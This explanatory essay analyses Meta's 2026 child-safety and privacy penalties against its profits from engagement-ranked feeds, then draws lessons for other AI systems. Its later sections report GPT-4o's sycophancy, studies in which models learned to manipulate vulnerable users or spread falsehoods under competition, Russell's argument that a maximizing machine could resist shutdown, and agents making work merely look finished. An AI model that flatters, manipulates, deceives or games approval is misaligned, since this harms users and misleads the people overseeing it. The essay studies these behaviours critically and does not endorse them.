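The three privacy penalties total $31.4 billion. The cases about design and children total about $13.8 billion, not counting payments that depend on other companies or states.

The FTC penalized Facebook after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Meta’s $17 billion child-safety settlement is the biggest tech payout ever* that regulators called the penalty almost 20 times larger than any earlier privacy penalty in the world. It equaled 7% of Facebook's revenue that year. The violations concerned what Facebook told users about their data and who could get it, so the company could have committed them with a chronological feed.

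New Mexico's privacy case grew out of the same scandal. In September 2026 a jury found that Facebook had misled people in the state roughly 43.9 million times. The law allows up to $5,000 per violation, for a maximum of $219.5 billion, but Judge Francis Mathew reduced this to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation. According to *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $25 billion* (2026), the state had asked for $35 billion to $40 billion and Meta had argued for no more than $3.4 billion. Vanian (2026) reports in *Meta ordered to pay $25 billion penalty* that interest accrues at 15% a year until Meta pays. That is $3.75 billion a year, about three times Meta's average yearly payment under the settlement with the states.

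New Mexico's case covered privacy, but the state also said that Meta had lied about how it handled hate speech and misinformation, according to The Straits Times' *Meta ordered to pay US$25b to New Mexico* (2026). Ranking affects how far such posts spread, so part of the penalty has some connection to the feed. But Meta could have avoided that part without changing the feed if it had described it honestly.

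Even the $13.8 billion overstates the punishment for engagement optimization, because it also covers claims about young children's data and sexual exploitation. The $6 million Los Angeles verdict was the penalty most directly tied to design.

### Meta's earnings since 2012

This record comes from Meta's annual reports and its results for 2026. The user numbers for 2012 and 2017 cover only Facebook, while the later ones include everyone who used at least one of Meta's apps on a given day.

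| | Revenue | Net profit | Daily users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | $5.1 billion | $0.05 billion | 0.62 billion |
| 2017 | $40.7 billion | $15.9 billion | 1.40 billion |
| 2019 | $70.7 billion | $18.5 billion | 2.26 billion |
| 2022 | $116.6 billion | $23.2 billion | 2.96 billion |
| 2025 | $201.0 billion | $60.5 billion | 3.54 billion (September) |
| 2026, nine months | $181.7 billion | $52.5 billion | 3.64 billion (September) |

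Meta's revenue grew about fortyfold from 2012 to 2025. Its profit grew much more, but 2012 is a misleading starting point because share awards linked to Facebook's stock market listing nearly wiped out that year's profit. Over the whole period, Meta made about $381 billion in profit. The settlement's guaranteed $12.7 billion is 3% of that total and 21% of Meta's profit for 2025. News reports usually compare the settlement with a single year's profit, which makes it look larger than it is because the conduct lasted for years.

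The settlement did sharply reduce operating income in one quarter. In the three months to September 2026, Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.6 billion, up 26%, and operating income of $13.0 billion, down 37%. Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) puts the settlement charge at $9.89 billion. Without it, operating income would have risen 11% to $22.9 billion. The operating margin would still have fallen from 40% to 35%, because other costs grew faster than revenue. The charge lowered it further, to 20%.

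The charge is smaller than the $12.7 billion Meta has guaranteed, perhaps because money paid later is worth less today. At an interest rate of 5%, ten equal yearly payments totaling $12.7 billion would be worth about $9.8 billion today. Spreading the payments also lets Meta keep more cash in the early years. Its free cash flow, the cash left after investment, was negative $2.1 billion that quarter, mainly because of $34.9 billion in capital spending, much of it on AI. In 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the AI company Scale AI, more than it has guaranteed the states over ten years.

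### How investors reacted

Investors reacted most strongly to the smallest penalties. Meta's shares held fairly steady on March 25, when the Los Angeles jury ruled, then fell 7.9% the next day, according to Newser's *Stocks Just Had Their Worst Day Since Iran War Began*. The two March verdicts had cost Meta less than $380 million. Part of the fall had other causes. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost 2.4% as hopes for peace with Iran faded and oil prices rose, and Vawda (2026), in *Chart Alert*, also blamed layoffs at Meta. But Meta fell 5.5 percentage points more than the index, a difference of about $80 billion at the company's August value of $1.46 trillion.

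Morningstar's *Meta* called the two penalties negligible and attributed the fall in Meta's share price to investors' fears of similar lawsuits in dozens of states and of laws forcing platforms to check ages, remove features and change their algorithms. The analysts thought the market had overreacted, partly because most of the users Meta earns money from are adults. They also thought a uniform federal standard might help Meta, since smaller companies would find it harder to comply.

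Later penalties had less effect on the share price. The shares fell by less than half a percent in after-hours trading when the judge in New Mexico's child safety case added $567 million, as Ortutay and Yu (2026) reported in *Meta hit with half-billion fine, compared by judge to polluting factory*. On the day of the states' settlement, the shares rose as much as 4% and closed up about 1%, according to an Associated Press report republished by Middle Tennessee State University. Investors had feared a much larger payout from the trial, according to Axios' *Meta agrees to $17 billion deal* (2026). The share price may already have allowed for a worse outcome, so the rise doesn't mean that investors thought the settlement was cheap.

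The October order is harder to interpret because Meta published its results a few hours later. The shares rose more than 5% after hours, even though investors already knew about the $25 billion order and the settlement charge (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). The next day, the shares closed down 7%. Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Sinks 694 Points as Meta Stock Slumps After Earnings* attributed the fall to negative free cash flow and AI spending. The Nasdaq lost 2.6% that day, and oil passed $100 a barrel. Investors may have reassessed the New Mexico order overnight, but $25 billion is only 1.7% of Meta's August value, and they expected an appeal.

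### Whether optimization still pays

For a company that cares only about money, optimizing for engagement pays as long as

extra profit > (probability of a penalty × its size) + profit lost to forced changes

Spread evenly over ten years, the guaranteed settlement costs Meta $1.27 billion a year, or 2.1% of its 2025 profit. If engagement optimization produces more than 2.1% of Meta's profit, it earns more than the settlement costs.

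That comparison leaves out the other costs. The next table adds them one at a time, treating each as certain and spreading one-time payments over ten years. It assumes that the limits on teenagers reduce Meta's revenue by 1% and don't reduce its costs. For private lawsuits, it assumes that each of the nearly 2,500 plaintiffs in the Los Angeles proceedings wins $4.2 million from Meta, as the first one did.

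| Cost added | Per year | Running total | Share of 2025 profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed settlement | $1.27 billion | $1.27 billion | 2.1% |
| Revenue lost to limits on teenagers | $2.01 billion | $3.28 billion | 5.4% |
| Settlement payments that depend on rivals | $0.53 billion | $3.81 billion | 6.3% |
| New Mexico child safety case | $0.09 billion | $3.90 billion | 6.5% |
| Private lawsuits | $1.05 billion | $4.95 billion | 8.2% |
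| Largest possible EU fine, once | $1.20 billion | $6.15 billion | 10.2% |

Even on these pessimistic assumptions, optimization pays if it accounts for more than about a tenth of Meta's profit, which it probably does. Time spent fell by 10% to 20% with chronological feeds in 2020. If Meta's 2025 revenue had fallen by the same proportion, the company would have lost $20 billion to $40 billion, nearly all of it profit, because showing fewer advertisements saves little money.

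The answer changes if the alternative is a milder feed that loses only 3% of revenue, or about $6 billion a year for Meta. That is roughly as much as all the penalties and forced changes in the table. The last few percent of engagement may therefore not be worth having, if giving it up would have kept Meta out of court. To stay out of court, Meta would have had to drop the features the states sued over, such as late-night notifications to teenagers, not just rank posts a little differently.

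Optimizing for American teenagers in particular may also have lost Meta money. The settlement over them was $1.27 billion, or 0.6% of Meta's revenue. If the extra engagement from teenagers in the states covered by the settlement brought in less than $1.27 billion, Meta would have done better without it, unless those teenagers kept the habit as adults.

Delay makes penalties a weaker deterrent. At 5% interest, a company that earns a dollar and has to pay it out 15 years later can cover the payment by setting aside about 48 cents at the start. A penalty also looked much less likely in 2012, when Section 230 seemed likely to stop most such lawsuits, but by 2026 that protection looked weaker. The states were expected to seek about $200 billion at trial. If Meta thought it had more than about a 6% chance of losing that much, guaranteeing $12.7 billion made sense on expected cost alone. The law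 professor Mary Graw called the settlement "a business decision" for this reason (Insurance Journal, 2026).

A fixed settlement also does little to discourage further optimization. Gioino (2026), in *Don't praise Meta 'for what the court orders them to do'*, compares Meta's settlement with the American tobacco settlement of 1998, under which cigarette companies have paid over $240 billion in 25 years, or nearly $10 billion a year. Tobacco payments rise with cigarette sales, so each extra pack costs the companies something, whereas Meta owes the same $12.7 billion however long adults spend scrolling. The time limit on teenagers and the threat of new cases might still restrain Meta. Susan Li, its finance chief, told analysts in October that more youth-related trials were due within months, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race*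 (2026).

New Mexico's privacy order shows how large that threat could be. The $25 billion comes to about $12,000 for each state resident. At that rate, Meta would owe about $4 trillion nationwide, nearly three times what it was worth in August. Courts are unlikely to impose that, and the order may be overturned on appeal. But if judges began to count each deceptive statement about addictive design in the same way, the costs in the table would be far too low.

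### Other explanations for Meta's success

The deterrence calculation depends on how much of Meta's profit comes from ranking by engagement, since Meta had other advantages too. Bursztyn and colleagues' study of college students suggests that friends keep each other on Facebook and Instagram. Meta also bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. WhatsApp is mainly for messages, so many of the people Meta counts as users may hardly see a ranked feed.

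Advertising technology is probably the most important rival explanation for recent growth. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta's advertising revenue rose 27%. It showed 14% more ads and charged 12% more for each. Daily users rose 3%, so the number of ads per user rose about 11%. PPC Land reports that Li credited the increase in ads to engagement, new users and changes in how many ads Meta shows. Even if better recommendations caused the whole 11% increase, they would explain less than half of the revenue growth. They would explain even less in the United States and Canada, where prices rose 20% and the number of ads only 9%.

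Mark Zuckerberg attributed the gains in advertising to Advantage+, a set of AI tools for advertisers that was bringing in revenue at a rate of $75 billion a year (MediaPost's *Meta Boosts Advertising In Q2, Tries To Reassure Investors On AI* (2026)). Meta (2025) had earlier reported a rate of more than $50 billion a year for Reels. Neither number measures how much revenue the product added, since advertisers would have spent some of the money on Meta's apps anyway. The two numbers also overlap, because a company can use Advantage+ to buy ads in Reels.

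Meta's only annual fall in revenue gives some idea of how much advertising technology matters. In 2021 Apple began requiring apps to ask iPhone users before tracking them across other companies' apps and websites, which made advertisements harder to target. Meta estimated that the change would cost it about $10 billion in 2022, nearly eight times the yearly cost of the guaranteed settlement. Its revenue fell 1% that year, although competition from TikTok and a weak economy also contributed.

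These explanations partly overlap with ranking. People who scroll for longer give the advertising software more behaviour to learn from, so a more engaging feed can also raise the price of advertisements. Friends and acquisitions can't explain how TikTok drew users' time away from Instagram.

Extra revenue of about 3% would cover every cost in the deterrence table, so optimization can be profitable even if ranking doesn't explain most of Meta's success. Meta told investors that improvements to its recommendations had raised time on Facebook by 5% in the third quarter of 2025 alone. The company had an interest in making its AI spending look worthwhile, and 5% more time doesn't necessarily bring 5% more revenue. But that increase came on top of the gains ranking had already produced since 2012.

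## What the case shows about other AI systems

Companies can build other AI products the way they built their feeds, by choosing something to measure and training software to raise it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has for years cited social media as an example when warning about maximizing systems, which push a measured target as high as they can without a stopping point. If feeds are the closest thing to a maximizing system that billions of people already use, how companies have treated them since 2012 is some guide to how they will treat other AI.

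### Russell's argument

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell argued that software rewarded for clicks can get more of them either by finding posts the user already likes or by changing the user into someone whose clicks are easier to predict. He thought people with extreme political views were more predictable, so the software would tend to make users more extreme. He repeated the argument in a 2022 World Economic Forum interview, *What is AI?*, but added that it rested on mathematical models and that platforms were not sharing the relevant data.

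The argument depends on how far ahead the software optimizes. Suppose a user sees 100 posts a month in a varied feed and clicks on 10. A month of angry political posts would get only 8 clicks, but then leave the user clicking on 15 posts a month. Over six months, the varied feed gets 60 clicks and the political one gets 83. Software that optimizes only for the next click would never choose the political posts, while software that optimizes for clicks over six months would.

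Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed that short-sighted software can still exploit such an opportunity. In one test, a program had to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero. Guessing above 0.5 for one of them added at least 0.25 to the average squared error, but made the other number perfectly predictable in the next round. Ordinary training reduced the current error and did not teach the program this trick. The researchers then trained several programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. The programs often learned the trick, because this selection favoured those that had benefited from it. In a simulated news feed, the same kind of selection made users' interests change sooner and further. The researchers assumed in the simulation that recommendations change people, so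 the results don't measure how much they do in reality.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues proposed a way to measure how much a new recommender would change users' tastes before it is released. They compared how much simulated users valued the items they chose with how much they would have valued the same items if their tastes had developed under random recommendations. If a user's interest in political videos would have been 0.4 under random recommendations but rose to 0.9 under the new recommender, each political video chosen would add 0.5 to the measure. A recommender that planned ahead and a short-sighted one both pushed users' tastes towards a single point, but the one that planned ahead did so more strongly and scored 35% worse. When the researchers penalized recommenders for shifting tastes, the recommenders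 still produced engagement.

Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence of this kind happens in practice. In a later experiment on X, Gauthier and colleagues found that a real feed can change opinions. But opinions shifted only in a conservative direction, whereas Russell's mechanism should also have pushed left-wing users further left, and there was no significant change in which party people identified with. There is no evidence that the feed changed opinions because doing so made users easier to predict. The experiments on a copy of YouTube, which found no detectable polarization, also count against the strong version of Russell's claim.

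A recommender can also make a temporary change in behaviour permanent. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomized experiment on a content moderation campaign that was meant to do social good. The recommender learned from what people did during the campaign and changed their feeds, and the platform remained more engaging afterwards. Software that keeps learning from what people do can have this effect without planning to change anyone.

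### Why feeds are imperfect maximizers

Most feeds are much less far-sighted than the system in Russell's argument. They mainly predict what a user will do with the next few posts, although Carroll and colleagues noted growing interest in reinforcement learning, a training method that can reward software for much later results. YouTube and Meta were among the companies working on it. Feeds also contain many human-written rules, such as X's penalty for posts that users are likely to report. And companies keep changing the target. YouTube replaced clicks with watch time, and Facebook stopped counting angry reactions.

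The software did nothing to resist those changes, but feeds provide almost no evidence about whether the danger Russell describes is real. In his theory, a capable machine that is certain of its objective has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the objective afterwards. He proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want, so that they ask permission and accept correction.

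Recommender systems are better evidence about companies than about other AI systems. A platform that tests thousands of changes and keeps the ones that raise engagement works rather like the selection in Krueger and colleagues' experiment. This could produce a feed that changes users' habits even if no engineer intended it and the ranking software optimizes only for the next post. Managers can also defend the target, as Zuckerberg did with Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" metric. The company and its software together are therefore closer to a maximizing system than the software alone.

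Users and creators contribute too. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute describes how American politicians, like the Polish party on Facebook, learned to be less civil because uncivil posts got more attention.

### A chatbot trained on approval

A chatbot writes its own answers instead of ranking other people's posts, so training it on users' reactions affects what it tells them. During reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The company chooses the signals and their weights, much as a platform chooses the weights in a ranking score.

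In April 2025 OpenAI added a training signal for GPT-4o based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says this and other changes probably weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Some expert testers had thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but it did well in A/B tests and OpenAI released it.

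Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Four said that people who tried this version were more likely to return each day. Users complained almost immediately after the release on April 25. When one mockingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28 and finished in about a day. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. Facebook's tests had a similar weakness, since removing penalties for clickbait looked good after a month and bad after two years.

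OpenAI corrected its mistake in days, while Facebook took more than a year to stop counting angry reactions. This suggests that users can quickly punish a chatbot for absurd flattery. They were less effective against milder flattery. OpenAI went back to its March version, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic, and kept it as the default until August.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful death lawsuits. These cases can't show how often the chatbot caused a crisis, because people in distress also seek it out. A study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people for a month and found the worst outcomes among the heaviest users, but it has the same problem.

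A flattering chatbot can endanger a few people without annoying the rest. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. If manipulation raised approval among that 2% from 50% to 100%, average approval would rise by one percentage point. An A/B test would show an improvement, and most of the testers would have seen nothing wrong.

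OpenAI's next default model, GPT-5, was less flattering and better at recognizing distress, but some users found it cold. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that competition had never been stronger. An attached memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI also let people choose a friendlier personality. Within months of the scandal, competition was pushing the company back towards engagement, as competition from TikTok had pushed Meta.

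OpenAI eventually retired GPT-4o in February 2026, despite protests from people attached to it. Fortune (2026) put its remaining audience at 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, or perhaps 100,000 people a day. Retiring it showed restraint, but OpenAI risked losing few users.

### Companions and advertisements

Companion apps sell emotional attachment to a chatbot. Replika, which lets people create a chatbot friend, used OpenAI's technology in 2020, and many of its users fell in love with their companions. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, some users wrote that they needed the companion to manage depression or suicidal thoughts. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the technology and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed answers about eating disorders and suicide. She later told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm from training chatbots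 to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." OpenAI and Replika stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. By late 2025, OpenAI was planning to allow erotic conversations for adults in ChatGPT.

Courts have started to treat chatbots as part of the same problem as feeds. In New Mexico's case against Meta, the court ordered safeguards for chatbots too.

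Advertising could give chatbot companies a stronger incentive to keep people talking. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) denied that the company wanted to hold people's attention, but said it tracked whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly. People may return often because the tool is useful, as OpenAI argues, or because they have become dependent on it. Kleinberg and colleagues' model of a user with two selves describes the same ambiguity.

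ChatGPT began showing advertisements in early 2026. By August they were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's goal is $100 billion by 2030, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) put the weekly audience at 1.2 billion people in October. With that audience, $100 billion would be about $83 a year per weekly user, whereas Meta's 2025 revenue was about $57 per daily user. To reach that goal, OpenAI would have to attract many more users or earn considerably more from each than Meta does.

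That doesn't have to mean longer conversations, because advertisers on ChatGPT mostly pay for clicks or other results. One conversation about buying a sofa may be worth more than hours of companionship. Each answer also uses computing power, which makes idle conversation more expensive to supply than another video. OpenAI says that advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers and, as quoted by PPC Land, that it "does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." But Meta also sells results to advertisers, and it still wants people to stay as long as possible. The Decoder points to Google Search and YouTube as products whose advertising started out harmless and grew under pressure for revenue.

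### Models that compete for an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether competition alone would make language models less honest. Two small models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts based on real products, candidates and news stories. Another model played an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who chose between pairs of messages. El and Zou then trained Qwen and Llama on the winning messages and the audience's reasons for choosing them. A separate model checked the messages for falsehoods.

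| Model and task | Wins against its untrained version | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Falsehoods became more common in five of the six cases, even though the instructions told the models to be truthful. One post about a bombing raised the death toll from 78 to 80. El and Zou emphasize that disinformation in Qwen's posts rose by 188.6%, which sounds worse than the same change stated as a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate, so a model can gain popularity without dishonesty. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate but hardly won more often,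 which suggests that some of the harm was a side effect of the training and brought no advantage.

The audience was simulated, but some of the gains carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches 56.2% of the time in a test. A seller would probably want that advantage, and any false claim would harm the buyer.

### Which lessons carry over to AI agents

AI agents carry out tasks such as writing software or buying supplies with little supervision. Five features affect whether companies would profit from agents that pursue a target too hard.

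| | Engagement-maximizing feeds | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Advertisers | Usually the customer who assigns the task |
| How visible and traceable harm is | Spread over many people and years | Often obvious to the customer, less so to outsiders |
| How easily customers leave | With difficulty, because their friends stay | Easily at first, but less so once a business depends on the agent |
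| How fast rivals can copy | TikTok's largest rivals copied its format within three years | Probably fast, since many companies can train on customer feedback |
| Whether harm can be undone | Partly, since habits and opinions can persist | Not always, for example after an agent deletes records or sends money |

The first two features are the best reason to doubt the analogy. A company that pays for an agent to write software will notice if the software doesn't work, and it can stop paying. Facebook's users paid nothing and mostly couldn't tell what the ranking was doing to them. An agent may also leave a record of each action, which would help a court connect the harm to a decision. And a company will find it harder to blame others for what its chatbot wrote than for what its users posted.

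This protection is much weaker when the customer benefits and somebody else is harmed, as with El and Zou's sales pitches. The customer has little reason to complain, and a rival whose agent avoids such harm may lose business. Feeds are a good guide to these cases because platforms kept optimizing for engagement while much of the harm fell on people who weren't paying them. Paying customers can also be misled into approving bad work. An agent that learns to make its work look finished would get good customer ratings until someone checked the work carefully.

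The analogy is weakest for harm that nobody can reverse. OpenAI could restore an older model in a day, and Meta could pay the states years after the conduct they sued over. Russell's example of a badly specified objective is a machine that removes acid from the oceans by using up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, which no settlement could remedy. He compares algorithms to medicines, which governments began to regulate only after drugs sold without any official check had killed or injured hundreds of thousands of people.
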